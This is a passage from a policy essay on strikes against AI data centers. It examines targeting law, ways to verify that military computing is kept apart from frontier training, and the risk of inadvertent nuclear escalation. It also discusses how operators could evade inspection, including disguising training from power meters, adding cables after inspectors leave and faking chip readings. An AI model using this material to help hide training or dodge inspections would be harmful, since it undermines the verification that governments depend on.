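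Just Security gives less weight to contracts, because the building itself must serve the military to be a lawful target. It also notes that a data center isn't a military objective just because someone once trained a military model there, since destroying it would not affect existing copies of the model.

A model still in training is harder to classify. A tank factory is a military objective even though the tanks will fight somewhere else. A campus training a model for an army on secret data looks much like that factory, while one training a general-purpose model looks more like an electronics warehouse with a few soldiers among its customers. Davit Khachatryan considers such a warehouse in *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026), about Ukraine's strikes on a Russian online retailer. He argues that the "purpose" criterion excludes goods that a soldier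 might later buy.

Frontier models fall between the two cases. The Pentagon has agreements to use AI from eight companies on its classified networks, so an attacker could reasonably expect it to adopt at least some of their next models. The attacker would still have to show a definite advantage, and delaying a model by six months offers hardly any advantage in a war that both sides expect to end in six weeks. The narrower reading seems better for general-purpose models, because under the broad one almost any large collection of AI chips could qualify as a lawful target unless the defender had plenty of alternatives.

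The United States also has an unusually broad view of economic targets. Its manual allows attacks on objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, which can include oil that pays for a war. Most states and commentators reject this, because nearly every business in a country helps to pay for its wars. Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army lawyer, defends a limited version in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026). He argues that an attacker may sometimes be able to trace the money from a particular facility to military operations, but that each extra step makes the military advantage of an attack less certain. A chatbot's subscription fees would usually be too many steps removed from a missile. A rival could still use the American argument against the United States, which has 45 percent of the world's data centers,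 according to Moffet and Travers.

Whichever view is right, an attacker has to assess the object itself rather than the company that owns it. Khachatryan warns that governments may be tempted to forget this when they use sanctions lists, because each entry already has an explanation of why the company matters to the enemy. The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba as a Chinese military company therefore doesn't make Alibaba's data centers military objectives. American ownership doesn't make a building in Dubai a military objective either, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) pointed out after Iranian media listed American companies as targets.

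### Nuclear plants that power data centers

Article 56 of the Protocol prohibits parties from attacking a nuclear power station, even one that is a military objective, if the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The same limit applies to other military objectives nearby. A station loses this protection only if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A reactor that powered a classified data center might meet the first condition but would rarely meet the second, since an attacker could usually hit the power lines or the data center instead.

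These rules bind Russia and Ukraine because both are parties to the treaty. In a war involving the United States, only the customary rule would apply. It requires attackers to take "particular care" around such stations. Article 56 protects nuclear stations that generate electricity, but not enrichment plants or research facilities. If Amentum builds its planned reactors at Savannah River, the tritium plants on the same site would not share the reactors' protected status, but an attacker would still have to avoid causing a radioactive release from the nearby reactors.

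### The defender's duty to separate

Article 58 requires parties, including the side that owns the data center, to keep military objectives away from civilians and civilian objects as far as feasible, and the ICRC regards a similar duty as customary law. If the defender ignores this duty, the attacker must still follow the rules on targeting.

An army can comply by using its own data centers. South Korea has a separate one for defense, and Just Security notes that when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. If the army needs a commercial provider, it can ask for separate buildings or movable modules. If that is impossible, it can at least avoid sharing machines with hospitals and banks.

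Moffet and Travers think states must physically separate military and civilian computing. Hickey and colleagues, who advise companies for the law firm Mayer Brown, doubt this is always feasible, because a government customer may buy the same service as everyone else. They also warn that separating customers only by software may let an enemy argue that the shared hardware serves the military.

Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime choices about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians during a war. By this reasoning, the American plans to put commercial data centers on military bases would increase those risks.

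Companies that accept military work may also have to bear the losses if they are attacked. In *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, Abuwasel (2026) describes how the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables during the Spanish-American War of 1898. The company's concessions required it to carry official Spanish messages. In 1923 a tribunal ruled that the United States owed the company nothing. Abuwasel expects claims against the states that attacked data centers in 2026 to fail too.

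### An Amazon site, a Yandex site and an invented campus

Iran's attacks on the Amazon sites in the Gulf were probably unlawful on the public evidence, none of which shows that the sites were doing military work at the time. An attacker has to establish what a building does before hitting it, so the explanation that Iran attacked to identify the sites' role makes Iran's legal position worse. If Iran had reliable intelligence that a site was running targeting software for American forces, that site would have been a military objective, and the dispute would be about whether the attack was proportionate. On the American view, Iran could then have ignored damage to the banks' servers in the same building when judging proportionality.

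The legal case for Ukraine's attack on the Yandex site at Sasovo has a different weakness. *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes President Zelensky as saying "we always respond in mirror-like fashion". But Article 52 of the Protocol, to which Ukraine is a party, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine gave a much better kind of justification for an earlier strike on a data center in occupied Prymorsk. *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase* (Militarnyi, 2026) quotes Ukrainian forces as saying that attacks on such infrastructure disrupt Russian command and logistics. If Ukraine made a similar claim about Sasovo and supported it with evidence, that site could be a lawful target too.

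The two supercomputers at Sasovo helped train YandexGPT, the company's general-purpose model, which alone would show only a possible military use. But The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reports that the data center is inside the Sasta machine-tool plant. If the plant supplied arms makers and Ukraine was aiming at it, the plant could be a military objective. The data center would then be part of the target if it shared the building, and collateral damage if it didn't. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reports that nobody was injured, but low casualties don't make it lawful to attack a civilian object.

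For the third case, suppose the invented countries Arvia and Borland are already at war. A Borland company has a campus with six halls, fifty meters apart. The company is using five of them to train its next commercial model. The sixth is sealed and guarded, and runs software that Borland's army uses to choose targets. All six draw power from one substation.

| What Arvia might hit | Is it a military objective? | Main legal difficulty |
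|---|---|---|
| The sealed hall | Yes, because the army is using it | Staff inside, and fire spreading to the other halls |
| The five training halls | Probably not | Arvia would need good evidence of intended military use |
| The substation | Yes, if the sealed hall needs it | Civilians who rely on the same supply |
| All six halls as one target | No | Five of them are probably civilian |

Hitting the substation could stop the training run as well, but it may not be lawful, because the sealed hall probably has its own generators. If they could keep the hall running for weeks, losing the substation would hardly affect the army, and Arvia would struggle to show a definite military advantage.

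If the company had put all six halls under one roof, most lawyers would treat the whole building as a military objective, and on the American view Arvia wouldn't have to count the commercial chips as civilian damage. Arvia could then lawfully destroy the training run along with the targeting software, even if it mainly wanted to destroy the training run. The commercial chips would have more legal protection in a separate building fifty meters away than behind a locked door in the same building.

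### Lawful targets and escalation

If Arvia follows the law, it will spare the training halls and attack the sealed hall, which is the more dangerous choice. Borland's forces could do without next year's model, but they need the targeting software that night, and losing it might convince Borland's leaders that a larger attack was coming.

Early-warning radars are an even clearer example. They are military equipment, often far from towns, so in wartime an attack on one would usually be easy to justify. Acton also thought such an attack was among the most likely to cause a nuclear crisis. The Protocol gives special protection to nuclear power stations but not to nuclear command systems. Proportionality is a poor substitute, because commanders are used to estimating the harm from an explosion, while whether the attack led to nuclear war would depend on decisions the enemy had yet to make.

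The law also makes it harder for an attacker to reassure the country it attacks. Arvia would want to tell Borland that it had attacked only to slow AI. But to defend the strike as lawful, it would have to say that the data center was helping Borland's armed forces, and Borland's generals would already fear that the strike was aimed at those forces.

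## Proposals up to 2026 for proving that military work and frontier training are separate

Before any attack, Borland could have shown Arvia which of its data centers serve the armed forces and which train frontier models. It would have had to prove two claims. The first is that nobody does military work at a commercial campus, so both governments would know that attacking the campus could not weaken Borland's strategic forces. The second is that nobody is training a frontier model at a military data center, so a rival that feared a secret AI project would have no reason to attack the data center. Borland would want to prove both without revealing its models or war plans.

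Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, mentions close versions of both claims among the things governments might need to prove to each other to avoid a war. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example of what could go wrong without such proof. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, and begin sabotage.

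The claim about military work is much harder to prove. A frontier training run leaves traces in the power supply and the network, because thousands of chips work in step. Military work may consist of only a few thousand queries a day to a model that civilians also use, and metering can't distinguish military queries from civilian ones. Even reading the queries may not be enough. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a security tester and a criminal could use exactly the same words to ask for flaws in software. An inspector would have to know who was asking and why, which an army would want to keep secret.

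### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing at hidden sites or on spare chips at known ones.

A natural first step is a register of every AI chip, with its owner and location. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could track new chips well because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

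Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but might miss about a million, enough to fill 200 secret halls of 5,000 chips each. A register also doesn't record what a chip is being used for, and the listed owner may be a cloud company with a military customer.

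Satellites can look for undeclared sites without the host's permission. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that analyzed satellite images and found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are also imperfect evidence, because factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can also draw steady power day and night.

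### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check for training by measuring power use. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a meter, placed outside the chips, that detects this rhythm when an operator hides training inside a declared inference service. Over a long run, it catches most hidden training within a day. The best disguise still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model. A government that badly wanted a secret model might accept the extra computing.

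Inspectors need to take their own measurements. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the readings chips give about themselves reliably reveal training if the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could make up the readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Readings from an inspector's own probe on the power supply would be harder to fake. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of this kind on an Nvidia H200, including some with training hidden in ordinary service. However, a test on one chip in a cooperative laboratory doesn't show that the method would work on thousands of chips in a hall controlled by a hostile government.

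Cloud companies could do some of this sorting, since they know how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves between them. In 2025 Harack and colleagues wrote that it was very difficult to classify workloads reliably from this information, even when nobody was hiding anything. The later measurements suggest that training is easier to detect than they thought. But a rival government would have to trust the company's word, and the company's own government could forbid it to reveal military customers.

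*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a more intrusive method, in which automatic classifiers scan every user prompt and model response. The method is meant to catch forbidden AI research, but it could also detect some military work. No military would allow it on a classified network. On a commercial campus, it would mean scanning millions of private conversations, and it would still miss military questions that look civilian, such as an officer's question about fuel deliveries that could have come from a trucking company.

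Limits on the network between chips could restrict frontier training without anyone having to read the data the chips process. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes dividing a site into small groups of chips, called pods, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between them. Users' questions and the model's answers are short, so they would still travel quickly. A large training run has to move far more data between pods, so it would take perhaps 100 times as long. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser version, an adjustable cap on how many chips can be connected.

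This method suits military sites best, because inspectors can check cables and switches without learning which models the pods run. Its main weakness is that the owner could add cables after the inspectors leave. Researchers may also learn to train large models over slow links, and Harack and colleagues plan for that possibility. The limits may do less to slow reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model spends much of its time generating trial answers.

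Most of these methods depend on visits to the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but inspections take a lot of staff and can't be continuous. Inspectors can count chips and follow cables, but a row of servers looks the same whatever it is computing. The host may also fear what else the inspectors will notice. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he worried they would expose the security apparatus around him.

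Employees often know who the customer is, which a meter can't measure. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs, staff interviews and espionage among their six layers of verification, and consider them the closest to ready. These methods probably offer the best chance of uncovering military work on a commercial campus. They are least dependable when few people need to know about the work. Employees who told a foreign inspector about a classified contract could also go to prison.

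### Re-running the work in private

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced a more exact method, which both surveys above draw on.

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on. This is a short code calculated from the model's numbers that doesn't reveal them.
2. The owner keeps a full record of the training run.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask the owner to show which part of the record produced their fingerprints.
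4. They re-run small parts of the declared work to check that the results match.

Inspectors don't have to repeat much of the work. If 1 percent of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. But two runs of the same program can differ slightly even when nobody cheats, because chips don't always round numbers the same way. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to hide something in them.

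Re-running the work also requires access to the model and its training data. Harack and colleagues propose doing the re-run in a neutral data center that both countries build and guard. The owner's site would issue fingerprints of its data as it worked, and the owner would later bring the encrypted data to the neutral site. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints, run tests that both sides had approved, and release only the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting the evidence at the connection between a data center and the outside world, so that inspectors wouldn't have to trust every chip inside. It does not address hidden data centers.

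Some of the technology these proposals need already exists. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which shields data from whoever operates the machine and can certify which program is running. Harack reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used technology of this kind to run a jointly inspected program on private data without showing the data to one another. He thinks it is good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. The three organizations also cooperated willingly, which rival armies would not do.

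Stronger protections inside the chips would take years to spread, and nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip for hidden circuits without destroying it. Separate devices attached to the network might be ready after several months of concentrated work. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on data center computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about verifying compliance with rules for AI in weapons.

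### A sealed hall of 5,000 chips

Any agreement would probably have to exempt some military computing from inspection. Suppose it opens the commercial campuses but lets each army seal one hall of 5,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. The hall then performs

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

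In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The hall reaches 10²⁶ in about 19 months.

The sealed hall could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year and a half. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some took considerably fewer.

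The table compares the hall with limits that various groups have proposed. The treaty proposals are from 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in them.

| Operations | Who has proposed this limit | Time the sealed hall needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Two treaty proposals, as a ban on larger training runs | About 16 years |
| 10²⁶ | Anthropic, as a starting point for regulation when it supported California's AI law | 19 months |
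| 10²⁵ | One treaty proposal, as a ban; Anthropic since June 2026, as a threshold for regulation | 58 days |
| 10²⁴ | Another treaty proposal, as a ban | 6 days |
| 10²³ | The same proposal, as a ban on further training of an existing model | 14 hours |

The case in the last row would cause the most trouble in practice, because an army has good reasons to adapt an existing model to its own secret data. Under the strictest proposal, a data hall doing ordinary military work could quickly break the rules.

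However, the calculation exaggerates what the hall could achieve. One sealed hall could plausibly produce a strong model late, but it would struggle to lead the field. The army would have to stop using the hall for intelligence and targeting for 19 months, while commercial models kept improving. A laboratory also needs computing for the many experiments researchers run before the final training run. An army might train less efficiently than Anthropic, which believes it is more efficient than its competitors. The company's statement also does not cover every model. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the statement bad news for agreements based on monitoring compute, but a reply noted that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

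Better training methods would let an exempt hall do more every year. If they halved the computing required, the 19 months would shrink to nine and a half. Linking ten halls would have a larger effect, reaching 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. A hall of this size draws around 5 megawatts, too little for satellites to find it reliably, so a country that declared one could build others in secret.

Making the exempt hall smaller would help, but it could have only about 790 chips if it were to stay under 10²⁵ operations in a year. Restricting the wiring looks better. If slow links made training 100 times slower, the full hall would need almost 160 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but it could still run models that answer officers' questions. A power meter outside the hall would also help, because disguising the training by the best known method would lengthen it from 19 months to about 37. Armies might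 object to the meter, since a sudden rise in power use could warn a rival that they were preparing a military operation. Inspectors could reduce that risk by having the meter report, after a delay, only whether it had detected training.

### Bombers and chemical plants

Arms control negotiators have faced similar problems with aircraft. A heavy bomber can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and satellite images can't show which are inside. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, dealt with this by counting each deployed nuclear-capable bomber as one warhead, even though a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. A bomber converted to carry only conventional weapons no longer counted, but it had to be distinguishable from the nuclear version so that inspectors could check.

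A similar rule could treat every sealed hall as if it trained models all year. A hall of 5,000 chips would then use up 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations of its country's annual allowance, and nobody would have to look inside. An army that divided its hall into pods joined by slow connections could have it removed from the count, like a converted bomber. The rule would work only if governments first agreed to limit their total training, which is a much larger concession than letting inspectors in. It would also count training that honest armies never did, which might tempt them to hide halls.

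Counting rules do not help show that a campus does no military work. A rule that counted every campus capable of military work as military would cover almost all of them. It would also encourage the assumption that data centers are military, which is what makes attacks on them so dangerous.

Another compromise is managed access, which lets the inspected country limit what inspectors see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection. The inspected country may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. It may also have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. But it must make a reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever it has hidden is harmless.

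Inspectors could use the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access procedure to count chips and examine cables in a military data hall while cloths covered the screens. The procedure would not help them find out what the hall was for. It even lets the host log off its computers, which an AI inspector would most want to examine. It has also had little testing, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

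Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, draws on the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can wipe surfaces and find traces of uranium long after the work has ended, but a computation leaves no comparable trace once the operator has erased the memory. The nuclear system also has an exemption similar to the sealed hall, because its rules allow a country to withdraw material from inspection to fuel submarines.

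### Would declarations give an enemy a target list?

Armies have a reason to refuse these proposals, because a government that declared its military data halls would be telling a rival where to find buildings that are fragile, hard to replace and lawful targets in a war. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to want the chips' locations kept secret.

The United States and Russia told each other where their missile silos and bomber bases were because each knew the other's satellites could see them anyway. Satellites can also see the largest data centers, so declaring their locations would give away little. Declaring a 5-megawatt hall would be much riskier, because a rival might otherwise never find it, and it couldn't survive a near miss the way a hardened silo might.

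Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in shipping containers, an idea they call highly speculative. Both countries would inspect the equipment and seal the container, and the army would then move it to a secret location. The container would keep transmitting data to show that nobody had tampered with it. The rival country might try to locate it by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and watching for a disturbance in the data. For repairs, the container would have to go back to the inspectors.

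A simpler option would be to declare only the civilian sites. The owner would let inspectors into the campuses where it says no military work takes place and say nothing about the rest. In the hypothetical case of 100 Chinese AI sites, 10 of which do strategic work, suppose inspectors correctly certify 60 as civilian. The chance that any one of the other 40 does strategic work would rise from 10 percent to 25 percent. This would help an enemy, but far less than a list of the 10 would.

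Certification reduces the risk that a strike will be mistaken for a nuclear attack, but it may make a strike more likely. A government that wanted only to slow AI would learn which 60 sites it could attack without touching China's strategic forces, so the owner might refuse certification. Kroenig and Massa thought that an attacker's fear of escalation helps protect dual-use targets, and a certified campus would lose that protection. Its legal status as a civilian object would be much clearer, but a government desperate enough to bomb a training run might not care about the law.

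A certificate would also go out of date as soon as the owner moved military work onto the campus, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring, or at least the right to return without warning. Both would be far easier at a campus with no military neighbors. For this reason, Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, which they could do now without new technology or a treaty. The American plans would instead put AI facilities on Army bases and at Savannah River, a nuclear weapons site that a foreign inspector would need permission to enter before counting the chips there.

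## Does the inadvertent escalation argument apply to strikes on AI infrastructure?

Keeping AI campuses away from military sites is worthwhile only if a strike on AI compute could plausibly start a nuclear crisis by mistake. The theory of inadvertent escalation applies fairly well to some classified data centers but poorly to ordinary training campuses. However, a government that detects incoming missiles won't yet know which building they will hit. Even if it correctly understands that the target is its AI program, it may have reasons to escalate.

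### Earlier versions of the argument

Several authors have made the argument in a sentence or a paragraph. In IAPS's review of AI deterrence, Oscar Delaney warns that a victim may see an attack on AI infrastructure as more escalatory than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that how escalatory such an attack would be depends on how integral the AI is to the victim's military capabilities. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centers that train and run military AI with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists.

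In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a scenario in which a government wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data center, fires missiles at it, and risks nuclear escalation for nothing.

None of these passages covers what a particular building does for a nuclear force or how soon anyone would notice its loss, as Acton did for radars and satellites. A longer analysis may exist, especially in classified or Chinese-language work.

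Strikes on data centers have entered ordinary policy debate. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". According to an article on a French technology site, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes also considers strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

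The Chinese news site Guancha described the targets as civilian infrastructure and reported that critics called the idea extremely reckless. An attacker who wanted to avoid a nuclear crisis would hope that Chinese leaders saw the targets the same way. But leaders responding to an actual strike might not, because they would have less time and more to fear than a journalist responding to a think tank.

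### Four conditions

For an attack on a facility to start a nuclear crisis by the route Acton described, four conditions should hold:

1. The facility serves nuclear operations.
2. Its loss affects those operations within minutes or hours.
3. The victim can think of few explanations other than preparation for a nuclear attack.
4. The victim has to act before it can find out which explanation is right.

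The table scores five kinds of facility, assuming two nuclear powers are already fighting a conventional war. A score of 2 means the condition clearly holds, 1 means it holds partly or in some circumstances, and 0 means it does not hold on the public evidence. The scores are rough judgments.

| Facility | Serves nuclear operations | Quick effect | Few other explanations | Must act before knowing |
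|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | 2: detects missiles | 2: minutes | 1: it may also help conventional forces | 1: if leaders want to launch before impact |
| Classified inference site | 1: perhaps, through intelligence | 2: minutes or hours | 1: it also supports conventional targeting | 1: if it was tracking missile launchers |
| Commercial cloud region | 0: none known | 1: some military users may notice | 0: economic damage, revenge, coercion | 0: there is time to investigate |
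| Weapons laboratory computer | 1: maintains warheads but doesn't direct them | 0: months or years | 2: few conventional reasons to hit it | 0: there is time to investigate |
| Training campus | 0: none known | 0: months | 0: slowing AI, economic damage | 0: there is time to investigate |

The argument applies only if all four conditions hold, so a zero on any one of them rules a facility out, whatever its total. Losing the laboratory computer would put no immediate pressure on anyone, even though it has the most obvious connection to nuclear weapons. Only the radar and the classified inference site have no zeros.

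The inference site's first score is the most uncertain in the table. It would be 2 if the site helped process missile warnings and 0 if the site was used only to draft supply reports, but the Pentagon does not publish enough to show which is closer to the truth. A training campus that also housed a classified inference hall would receive the hall's scores.

An attack that poses no risk of inadvertent escalation is not necessarily safe. As UNIDIR warns, strikes on an army's cloud computing in neutral countries could widen a war, even if nobody misunderstood the attack.

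### Which of Acton's mechanisms carry over

The crisis instability argument does not apply to strikes on a training campus, because destroying one eliminates no nuclear weapons and does not impair the detection of an attack. It would apply if Russia or China processed missile warnings at an AI site. Acton argued in 2019 that if China planned to launch before incoming missiles landed, an American attack on its warning systems could make Beijing fear losing its weapons unless it used them. China has since moved toward such a plan, but there is no public evidence that it processes warnings in commercial data centers.

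The damage-limitation window applies to a few American sites, if their software helps find mobile missile launchers or connects sensors to interceptors, but not to training campuses. A destroyed radar might take years to replace, but urgent software could be running at another site within days. Leaders who knew that would have good reason to wait, unless they expected the enemy to attack before the software was running again.

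Misinterpreted warning is the escalation mechanism that applies most easily to strikes on AI infrastructure, because it requires only a mistaken belief. A country with perfectly secure nuclear forces could still mistake a strike on a data center campus for the start of a larger attack. The likelihood of this mistake depends on how much its leaders can infer from the strike about the enemy's plans.

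### How much a strike tells the victim

The earlier launch calculation applied Bayes' rule to the loss of radars. It assumed a likelihood ratio of 20, meaning that the radars were 20 times more likely to be lost if a disarming attack was coming than if it wasn't. Their loss therefore raised the chance of an attack from 1 percent to about 17 percent, enough to justify dispersing missiles.

The loss of a training campus might be only twice as likely during a disarming attack as otherwise. The loss would then raise the odds of such an attack from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2 percent, which is far too low to justify dispersal.

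The starting point matters as much as the evidence.

| Chance of a disarming attack before the strike | After evidence twice as likely | After evidence 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 83% |

In the bottom row, the government would already have dispersed its missiles before the strike on the campus. The strike raises the probability to 33 percent, well below the 68 percent at which launching first began to look better in the most dangerous version of that calculation. Evidence as strong as the loss of a radar would raise it above 68 percent.

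Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less far-fetched if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. So strikes on AI infrastructure are most likely when leaders would start from one of the lower rows.

The likelihood ratio depends on whether leaders have a believable alternative explanation for the strike. Suppose they think an enemy planning a disarming attack would have a 10 percent chance of hitting the campus, and an enemy with no such plan only a 0.5 percent chance. The ratio is then 20, as high as for the radar. If they know that rivals have seriously considered strikes to slow AI, they might raise the second figure to 5 percent. The ratio would then fall to 2, making the strike much weaker evidence of a nuclear attack.

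This supports one of Acton's easiest proposals to implement, making defense officials more aware that an enemy may attack a dual-use system for conventional reasons. He suggested giving a senior official responsibility for this. The equivalent for AI would be to ensure that the officers who assess attacks know beforehand that the motive may be related to AI.

However, an enemy planning a disarming attack might bomb data centers first, hoping that the believable explanation for such a strike would make the victim hesitate. If leaders thought this raised the first figure from 10 percent to 40 percent, the ratio would rise from 2 to 8, and the probability from 2 percent to about 7.5 percent. But a disarming attack depends on surprise, and bombing a data center first would put the victim's forces on alert. Leaders who reasoned this way might even conclude that the strike made a nuclear attack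 less likely.

A plan to slow AI would explain any number of strikes on data center campuses, so those strikes should not count as independent pieces of evidence. A single strike on a communications satellite would be much more alarming because such a plan would not explain it.

### Missiles in flight, and the attacks that clear their way

The calculation assumes that leaders know what the enemy hit, but they may not know while missiles are still in the air. Nearly all the Chinese missiles known to be able to reach the American mainland carry nuclear warheads. If China put a conventional warhead on one and fired it at a campus in Indiana, American crews would see a type of missile that normally carries a nuclear warhead and could only guess whether this one did. Until it landed, they would have far stronger evidence of a nuclear attack than the loss of a campus would provide, and no one would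 take reassurance from the campus's low scores.

An American attack on a campus deep inside China would probably rely on aircraft or cruise missiles, which would have to get past Chinese air defenses. The obvious way is to destroy or jam the radars and command posts that direct those defenses. If any of those also served China's nuclear forces, the supporting attacks could meet all four conditions even though the campus met none. Acton warned about this kind of incidental attack.

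The attacker might also need to hit many sites. Suppose a country's AI compute is growing steadily and will double over the next year. If an attack destroyed half of it, and chip deliveries and construction continued as planned, the country would regain its old level in about seven months. If the attack destroyed 90 percent, recovery would take about eleven months. Damaged buildings and frightened investors would slow the recovery, but an attacker who wanted a delay of several years would probably have to keep attacking or hit chip factories as well. Either step would make the campaign look less like a limited operation against AI.

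Cyberattacks and insider sabotage avoid the problem of missiles in flight, but they are much easier to deny, which makes them hard to interpret.

### The fear of a decisive lead

Leaders could see a strike on a training campus as a threat to their nuclear deterrent even if the campus had never served the military, a concern that has no counterpart in Acton's work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists weapons that superintelligence might make possible, including sensors that can find submarines, systems that can locate every mobile missile launcher, and missile defenses strong enough to prevent retaliation. If leaders believe such weapons are coming, they would consider the strike strategic because they would lose their AI project while a rival continued its own.

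Suppose Arvia destroys Borland's campus and explains that it only wanted to slow Borland's AI. If Borland's leaders expect the winner of the AI race to dominate the loser, the explanation confirms their worst fear. They would be reacting to Arvia's actual aim rather than to a misunderstanding, so separating military from civilian computing wouldn't help, and neither would an inspector's certificate.

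The danger would develop over months or years rather than minutes, so Borland would have time to negotiate, rebuild or move its surviving chips to one project. It might also attack Arvia's campuses to even the race. Such an attack would not involve nuclear weapons at first, but both governments would have to work out the purpose of more explosions.

Arvia could make its explanation more reassuring by halting its own AI project. Delaney argues that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate, but that an offer of mutual restraint would make a settlement easier. Even if Arvia halted its project, Borland would still have to trust the country that had just bombed it.

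There are good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be so decisive. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which could be difficult. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the leader might never get far ahead, that a rival could steal its models, and that nuclear powers could probably harden their forces enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation. But leaders who shared these doubts would be less inclined to attack a campus. The countries most likely to launch such a strike are those that most fear a decisive lead, and their rivals may well share that fear.

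There is at least one encouraging precedent for a government tolerating a rival's project that it regarded as a grave danger. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Delaney guesses that there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China expected this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would take action severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, his estimate that mutual sabotage would restrain AI development. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does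 not back down. That is high for a confrontation between nuclear powers, although most such confrontations would not begin with missile strikes, since Delaney thinks cyberattacks are much more likely.

### Would anyone understand the signal?

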